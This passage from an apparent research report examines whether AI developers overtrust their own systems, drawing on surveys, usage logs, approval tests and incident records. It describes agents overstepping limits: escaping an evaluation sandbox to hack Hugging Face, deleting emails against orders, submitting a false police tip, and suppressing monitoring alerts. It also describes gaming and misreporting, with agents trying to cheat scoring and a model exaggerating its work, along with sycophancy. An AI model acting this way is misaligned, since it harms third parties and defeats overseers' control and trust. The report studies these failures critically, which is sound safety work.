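None of these studies tested staff at a frontier AI developer deciding whether to deploy a system. The doctors and programmers used AI tools that other people had built. Most participants also worked alone, but deployment decisions usually involve several people, who might correct or reinforce each other's overconfidence.

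The decisions also differ, because a student estimating a percentage or a doctor diagnosing a fictional patient is answering a question with a known answer, while someone approving an internal deployment has to judge how a new system will behave over months of work that nobody has yet assigned to it. Good calibration would not guarantee a cautious decision either. In the simulated Mars rover experiment, participants who had survived earlier storms took more risk without changing their estimate of it.

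A frontier developer could run a more direct test by giving the same logs of an agent's work to the researchers who trained the agent and to security and reliability engineers who did not. Each participant would write down 90% ranges for how often the agent would fail at various kinds of task over the next month, and say how much of its work they would leave unreviewed. If the researchers' ranges were narrower and contained the actual failure rate less often, and the researchers also proposed less review, that would support the middle version of the claim at a frontier developer. Because agents complete thousands of tasks, the company could have an answer for common failures within weeks, but severe failures would probably still be too rare to score.

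## Surveys and usage records from people who work with AI

Surveys and usage logs reflect everyday work more closely than experiments do, and some of them cover the staff of frontier developers. Surveys record how useful people think AI is, while logs record how much work they hand over and how often they step in. Together they show how much people rely on AI. This reliance is overtrust only if it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, so merging an agent's code without reading it could be careless with one agent but reasonable with a more reliable one.

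### What technical workers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools helped them. The largest group was academics and PhD students (129 people), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

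Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week's work, the calculation is:

speed gain = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

This person seems to work almost four times as fast, even if hardly anyone needed the website.

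The sample was not random. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and social media, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent, since two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same result but did not.

METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others' claims. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing a great deal of work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR could not judge the remaining two.

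Even an accurate estimate of value would not show whether someone trusts AI too much. An engineer might get twice as much done and also know exactly how often the agent breaks things. METR also asked what permissions people gave their agents, how they reviewed the work, and whether an agent had ever done something harmful and tried to hide it. Those answers would be more relevant to deployment risk, but METR did not have the capacity to analyze them for its report.

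### Why METR's own staff reported the smallest gains

METR's employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about its 2025 trial, in which programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and this may have made their estimates more accurate. Or they may have overreacted to the trial and given estimates that are too low. They may also do different work from other respondents, or be less free to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation.

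If METR is right, this is encouraging for AI developers, because it suggests that experts become more cautious when they see evidence of past misjudgment. But the staff's lower estimates may not be more accurate, and the survey did not measure what they actually gained. The difference could also arise because METR's staff and their contacts were far more likely to respond than strangers were, so the other groups may contain more enthusiasts. METR could distinguish between these explanations by describing the trial to a random half of respondents before asking for their estimates.

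Some evidence suggests that AI does save METR's staff time. METR (2026) examined the logs of seven technical employees who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that the tasks they did with Claude would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher who ran the analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the overall productivity gain was much smaller. The logs and the survey are compatible if many of the tasks that AI speeds up are not very valuable.

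METR's staff specialize in measuring AI, so their caution may not be typical of people who build it. In the rest of the survey, people who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. Anthropic (2026) linked a survey to usage data and found that people's expectations of AI vary systematically with how they use it. A survey that found AI specialists more trusting than the public would therefore be hard to interpret, since specialists might trust AI more because they know more about it, use it more, or use it for work it does well. A fair comparison would have both groups rate the same system doing the same task.

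### How Anthropic's engineers delegate and check

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

This answer is imprecise, though it sounds cautious. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked about delegation in bands of 20 percentage points, so the lowest band covers both people who delegated nothing and people who delegated almost a fifth of their work. Some respondents may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others light checking.

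In the interviews, engineers said they tended to give Claude work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept most design decisions for themselves. This is roughly how sensible supervision would work. But some also used Claude for subjects they knew little about, where they were least able to notice a mistake. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

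Many engineers said they trusted Claude with more work as they got used to it. One compared this to Google Maps, which the engineer had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed even on the daily commute. Unlike a bad route, which a driver soon notices, bad code may go undetected.

Some staff worried about what the study calls the "paradox of supervision". People need coding skills to supervise Claude, and those skills may fade if Claude does the coding. One employee worried less about being unable to work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A few did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice. If their concern is justified, a developer could lose some of its operating expertise just as it comes to depend more on agents. However, Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, and other engineers said they were learning faster than before.

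The survey was not anonymous, so employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their company's product. The company also examined 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, which do not have that problem. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. The average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became harder. People clearly relied on Claude more, but the transcripts do not record how carefully they read the results.

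Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this trend continued into 2026. For a year, employees have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often, and its success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The company takes this as evidence that Claude's code works.

A rise that large is probably due mostly to better models, but less careful checking could also make the agent look more reliable. A session counts as a success if another instance of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. If neither the engineer nor the judge notices an error, the session still counts as a success.

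Epoch AI, a research organization, studied 41 of the main contributors to the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI warns that the estimates are an upper limit on the time saved. Still, engineers who submit that much in a day are unlikely to have read it all as closely as code they wrote themselves.

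### Staff polls as evidence about safety

Anthropic also polls its staff when it assesses a new model. The results appear in the company's risk reports and in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release.

| Model and year | Staff polled | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | 11 said this was unlikely, rising to 15 after the company followed up |
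| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 18 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer? | 1 said it already could, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 130 | How much more do you produce than you would without AI? | Median of about 4 times as much |

The first poll was the company's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence because it considered the poll inadequate. The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was a chance below 50%, which covers everything from impossible to almost even odds. The questionnaire was labeled as a way to rule a safety threshold in or out and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

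Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given the results of its own trials.

These flaws would tend to make a model look less capable than it is, whereas polls about productivity may make it look more helpful. Employees at the same company could make both errors, relying on a model too much in their daily work while underestimating what it could do if it acted against them. This is an inference from the design of the polls, none of which tested it.

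The figure of 4 times as much output is also uncertain. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, quotes METR as suspecting that the staff had overestimated the gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company never made clear what the number means. If the figure is taken literally, AI would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, without burning out. But Anthropic estimated that its overall research progress had less than doubled in speed, partly because testing ideas still takes computing power.

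Anthropic's checks of specific claims provide better evidence of overestimation. In the first weeks after employees began using Mythos Preview, some said it had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic does not give the number of claims and notes that it followed up only positive ones, so it could not have found contributions that staff had underrated. Still, skilled people at a frontier developer overrated a new model's work, then corrected themselves once someone checked.

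Informal impressions remain important in assessing models. The system card for Mythos 5.1 cites extensive daily use as the main reason for concluding that the model could not replace the company's researchers. It also says the model often states guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is, so employees who took such statements at face value would overrate the model. The company knows about the problem because some employees questioned those statements.

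### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. By default, the agent asks for permission before it acts, but users can turn on full auto-approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a "turn", which is the work it does between receiving a message and stopping.

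| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The rise in auto-approval suggests that users trust the agent more, though they also interrupt it more often, which suggests closer attention. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. It concludes that they have not necessarily given up oversight. This is plausible because software is easy to test and someone who has used an agent hundreds of times may know when to worry.

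Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect people changing a default setting they dislike. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent without having caught a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and only 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

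The number of actions in each turn also matters. If a newer user's turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 12, interrupting 5% of the newer user's turns means one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns means 0.75. The experienced user would then interrupt a larger share of turns but interrupt less often per action. These action counts are only illustrative and come from a different Anthropic study, which compared novices and experts at the task at hand.

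Anthropic suspects that people trust agents too little. It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person almost five hours, yet only 0.1% of turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The company cautions that the five-hour figure measures task difficulty, while the 42-minute figure measures elapsed time. The model also succeeds at tasks of that difficulty only half the time, so the five-hour figure doesn't justify leaving its work unchecked.

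### Comparing reliance with errors

An invented example shows why records of approvals and interruptions cannot settle the question. Two groups of users have the same records because both turn on auto-approval and interrupt 90 of every 1,000 turns. In both groups, the agent makes a serious mistake in 30 of every 1,000 turns. The first group interrupts in time to stop 24 of those mistakes, so 6 get through. The second group stops only 3, so 27 get through.

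To tell the groups apart, a researcher would have to identify the turns that contained a serious mistake, including mistakes nobody noticed at the time. Even then, the second group might be knowingly accepting mistakes that are easy to fix, which would not be overtrust.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers partial evidence by comparing reliance with results in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, not in AI, so an accountant who knew exactly what a script had to do could count as an expert without being able to program.

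A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work they did. After adjustment for factors such as the type and value of the task, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top. The share of sessions that did not even partly succeed fell from 23% for novices to 8% or 9% for people with intermediate expertise or more.

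Experts' greater reliance seems at least partly justified, since failures fell by more than delegation rose. But Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify. Experts may also have produced more visible evidence of success, such as passing tests. The study could not follow the code after the session ended, so it would miss faults that caused harm later.

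The most direct evidence about missed errors is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate is not in itself a mistake. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

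Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5%. Boredom or growing trust could explain the decline, but testers were not asked what they were thinking. They also had less at stake than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and someone protecting a real company's data might read more carefully. Anthropic published the results to promote "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most of these requests, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

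If the result holds for ordinary users, the rise in full auto-approval may matter less than it appears to, because experienced users are giving up a check that catches few dangerous commands. A record of human approval would also be weak evidence that a person judged an action safe. A developer that counted approved actions as reviewed would overestimate its own oversight, even if its staff had never turned on auto-approval.

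## Incidents inside AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Approval logs record what people allowed an agent to do, but rarely what happened as a result. Incident reports start with a failure and trace it back to the decisions that led to it. In each case, it is useful to ask what staff relied on, what evidence they had, whether anyone had warned them, and who noticed the failure and when. The answers help distinguish overtrust from haste, commercial pressure, poor communication and novelty.

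### A flattering update that passed its tests

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. This was a public release, not an internal deployment, but OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of how staff approved it.

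OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update did well in automated tests and that the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release thought that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not specifically name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but had no test for it in the launch process. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

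The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured success partly by the same kind of rating used to train the model. The update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to get good ratings in the trial whether or not its advice was good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's head of model behavior as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback.

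Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests and the trial overrule the testers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is more sympathetic. Odd-seeming models are common during development, it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them, and OpenAI had hundreds of other signals to consider. Some made-up numbers show the difficulty. If 1 update in 10 has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones, then:

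chance of a flaw, given unease = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

On these figures, a company that ignored its uneasy testers would avoid bad consequences about three times in four. Ignoring them could still be a bad policy, because a week's delay does far less harm than giving a flawed model to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

Overtrust fits this case fairly well, although staff placed too much trust in their measurements rather than in the model. Commercial pressure fits too, since a company benefits from releasing an update that users like. The uneasy testers were experts, and their skill at judging how a model behaves in conversation is close to operating expertise. OpenAI gave their judgment less weight than the metrics, so the case does not suggest that it had too much expertise.

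### An alignment researcher's inbox

The clearest evidence of overtrust comes from a smaller case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let OpenClaw, an AI agent that neither she nor Meta had built, sort through her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that it deleted hundreds of emails anyway, and that she could not stop it remotely and had to go to the computer it was running on.

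According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She thought the agent lost her instruction because the size of her inbox forced it to condense its record of the conversation.

The Meta AI director relied on the agent because it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she "got overconfident" as a result. If her explanation is right, she learned almost nothing about the danger in those weeks, because the test inbox was too small to cause the problem. Another month of success on it would have made her more confident without making the agent any safer for her real email.

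Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that executives at Meta and other companies had already banned employees from using OpenClaw on their work machines.

Yue's job is to understand how AI systems go wrong, so she probably had more operating expertise than most users. She still generalized too far from a few good weeks. But she had not built the agent, so the case is not evidence that people trust their own creations too much. She also made her diagnosis after the event, when overconfidence was the natural explanation.

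### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a safety test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

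OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could cheat on tasks they could not solve. They put much of their effort into fooling a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The report also found that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, although an early article in Fortune (2026) had suggested that they might not have thought of it as cheating.

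The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 includes a detailed record of what its staff knew and did:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
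|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advise that the run does not need to stop |
| July 4 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal software service |
| July 5–6 | Responders discover that someone has gained administrator access to the service. They take it offline and close the gaps they have found |
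| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect the breach to their agents |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach on July 16. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. It had handled two security alerts about the same evaluation in the previous three weeks, but apparently did not yet suspect that its agents were responsible.

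The clearest warning was the outage on July 4, when agents disabled part of a large technology company's infrastructure. Responders found evidence of a serious compromise and repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations were running again within two days. A day later, agents reached the internet again by another route. The repairs were reasonable, but they addressed only the flaws the agents had used, not their tendency to look for more.

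### Whether OpenAI's staff were overconfident

OpenAI was running the evaluation to measure how well its models could hack, so it almost certainly considered that they might be good at it. But it overrated the isolated environment meant to contain them. Staff had tested that environment and relied on it, so they ran the models without the safeguards used in the public versions.

OpenAI also ran the evaluations without much supervision. It already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't use them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved their ability to detect this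 kind of behavior after studying the incident.

The decisions on June 27 and July 7 look like overtrust. So does the pattern across them, in which each problem that ended without serious harm was followed by more of the same work. These problems resemble the near misses that led participants in Dillon and Tinsley's rover experiment to keep driving. The pattern is not quite margin trimming, because staff added protections after the July outage instead of removing them.

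Poor communication explains much of the same evidence. One team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff found it in June. But OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Someone who knew all of this might well have kept the evaluations closed. If so, the company had the information it needed but did not get it to the people making the decision, which can happen even when nobody is overconfident.

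The attack's novelty is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet six weeks before the agents did so again in July. OpenAI does describe the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization, so nobody could have had much experience with that kind of attack.

Some of the relevant evidence was in data that OpenAI's researchers had the expertise to understand. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI identified both patterns after the attack, and apparently no one had looked earlier.

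The best way to choose between these explanations would be to read what the on-call staff wrote on June 27 and what the people who restarted the evaluations wrote on July 7. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of the early warnings when it published its findings. Its technical report concludes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its shorter summary, released the same day, concludes that they "should have".

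### The dispute over OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, this level includes models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

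Within days of OpenAI's announcement, outside experts argued that the research model had reached the threshold in the company's policy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*, quotes three of them, including Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Johnson thought the policy plainly supported this view but accepted that its wording left room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

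The two sides had already disagreed about the framework in February 2026, when critics argued that OpenAI should have added safeguards against misaligned behavior to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covered the allegation that omitting the safeguards also broke California's new AI safety law. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. After July, Johnson pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days.

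These disputes show a weakness in rules that depend on the developer's own assessment of its model. Staff who are too confident in a model's safety will tend to read ambiguous evidence as falling short of the threshold, so the rule may not apply when the company most needs it. However, a company that understood the danger might choose the same reading to avoid a costly delay.

### California's lawsuit

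On August 4, 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. California sued OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments adequately and misleading the public about its safety practices. The state wants the court to order changes, impose a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

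The complaint also covers internal deployment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

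California's case does not depend on overtrust, and part of it counts against that explanation. Boone reports that the state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. If staff knew the safeguards were inadequate and carried on, they accepted the risk rather than misjudged it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That description would fit either explanation, since people can fail to foresee something they should have. If the case leads to the release of internal messages, they may show whether staff misjudged the risk or accepted it.

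### Anthropic's models on real systems

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, affecting three organizations.

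Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a total of four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

Here the staff relied on an environment that a partner organization had built, and on that partner's understanding of how it would be connected. Someone could have found the mistake by testing the connection before the first run. Anthropic may have trusted its partner too much, but this kind of misunderstanding could happen at a company with any level of expertise, so it is weak evidence about whether skill at building models makes people overconfident.

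On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records. The site had marked it as spam, and no investigator had received it.

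In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classifies most of these behaviors as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

The police tip is an example of underestimating the harm a system can do. Filling in a web form is easy, and a model might do it correctly thousands of times. The danger depended on who would read the form, and Anthropic had left that to chance by choosing pages at random. A spam filter, not an Anthropic safeguard, kept the tip from reaching the police.

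The July review probably could not have caught this incident. Staff searched carefully for cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet by mistake, but this model was using live websites because its task required it to. The incident went unnoticed in their records for weeks longer.

Both companies' incidents also involved persistent agents. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use on long tasks. Developers valued and encouraged this trait, but it contributed to the failures when agents met tasks they could not or should not complete. This is a little like Miller's account of strengths carried to excess, although he was writing about companies, not their products.

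### Cases where caution held

Skilled developers do sometimes act on a risk before they have proof of it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them. These made the model's weights (its learned numbers) harder to steal and limited the model's use for developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a wide range of safety tests, including its first detailed assessment of whether a model was misaligned. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, went further, arguing that a company that might soon need such safeguards needs them already.

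The decision is evidence that expertise does not always lead to overtrust, since a very skilled team responded to its own uncertainty by adding protection. But it mainly concerned thieves and malicious customers, and staff may find it easier to doubt strangers than a model they work with every day. No one can tell whether the safeguards prevented any harm, because there might have been none without them.

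Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated search of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, which found several configuration mistakes that models had used. However, in evaluations run inside the company's own isolation software, no model had broken through to off-limits outside systems.

The incidents allow only a rough comparison between builders. Anthropic's models escaped from the environment its partner built but not from the one its own engineers built, which suggests that expertise in building environments can reduce risk. But OpenAI had also built and tested its own environment, and its agents escaped. The configuration mistakes are also near misses, so the lack of escapes from Anthropic's own environment does not prove that it is secure.

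OpenAI was also cautious when it decided to delay its Astra model, but it did so after the attack on Hugging Face, so the decision is better evidence that the company learned from failure than that it anticipated the risk.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

The time it took people to discover each failure varied enormously.

| Failure | First recognized by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a researcher's email | The researcher | Almost none |
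| Sycophantic ChatGPT update | OpenAI staff monitoring its use | About 3 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 2 days (9 for OpenAI) |
| False tip to police | Anthropic | Up to 81 days |

In three of these incidents, the people who noticed first had a strong reason to look. Yue saw her own emails disappearing, OpenAI's staff were watching for users' reactions to a new release, and Hugging Face was defending its own servers. The false tip, by contrast, harmed nobody at Anthropic and interrupted no one's work, and the police did not know it existed.

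This fits the expectation that internal users will quickly find faults that get in their way and be slow to find the rest. Four incidents are far too few to establish a pattern, and the sycophantic update was a public release with a huge number of users. Still, the long delays are a reason to doubt a developer's impression that its agents have been behaving well. On July 17, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on its systems, but OpenAI had not linked its agents to it.

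### What incident reports leave out

Companies decide which failures to publish. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The published cases may be the most serious, or just the ones a company could not keep private because they affected another organization.

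OpenAI set the dates covered by the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack and could redact information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers therefore learned much more about how the agents behaved than about how staff had supervised them, and almost everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

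News coverage may also exaggerate how often experts go wrong, because the media choose which cases to report. Fortune (2026) describes how Yue became the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. The incident drew attention because it was ironic that an AI safety specialist had lost control of an agent. If an accountant had lost the same emails, few people would have heard about it. Experts could therefore make fewer mistakes than other users and still account for most of the well-known ones.

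Incident reports rarely include the number of times that nothing went wrong. Anthropic's partly do, but the incident rate depends heavily on which activity is counted. Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 120 million. The test runs were only those in which a model might have reached the internet, while the transcripts included a vast amount of other activity, much of which probably carried little risk of this kind. Both rates leave out any incidents that the search missed.

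The June 27 alert is easier to recognize as a reason to stop the evaluation now than it was for the people on call, who did not know that agents would attack another company two weeks later. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI could test their judgment by showing engineers from elsewhere a mixture of old alerts, without the outcomes, and asking which ones they would have escalated. If most of those engineers would have let the evaluation continue, the staff on duty were probably no more overconfident than their peers.

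There is also no group of less expert developers to compare with, so the incidents support only the weak version of the claim, that expertise is no substitute for safeguards. Every major lab may well face the same challenge, as OpenAI says, but all of them employ many experts, so this doesn't show whether expertise raises deployment risk.

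## Outside reviewers' findings compared with developers' own

Since there is no developer with less expertise to compare against, the most direct test available is to have outsiders examine the same system and evidence as the developer and see whether they judge the risk differently. If outsiders usually rated the risk higher, that would suggest the developer was too confident. Finding that they usually agreed or rated it lower would weaken the idea that expertise leads to overconfidence.

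The comparison is imperfect even in principle. Outsiders have no product to sell, and employees know things about a model that they have never written down, so a difference in findings could come from incentives or information instead of expertise. When the two sides disagree, at least one is wrong, but because nobody knows the true risk, it is unclear which.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

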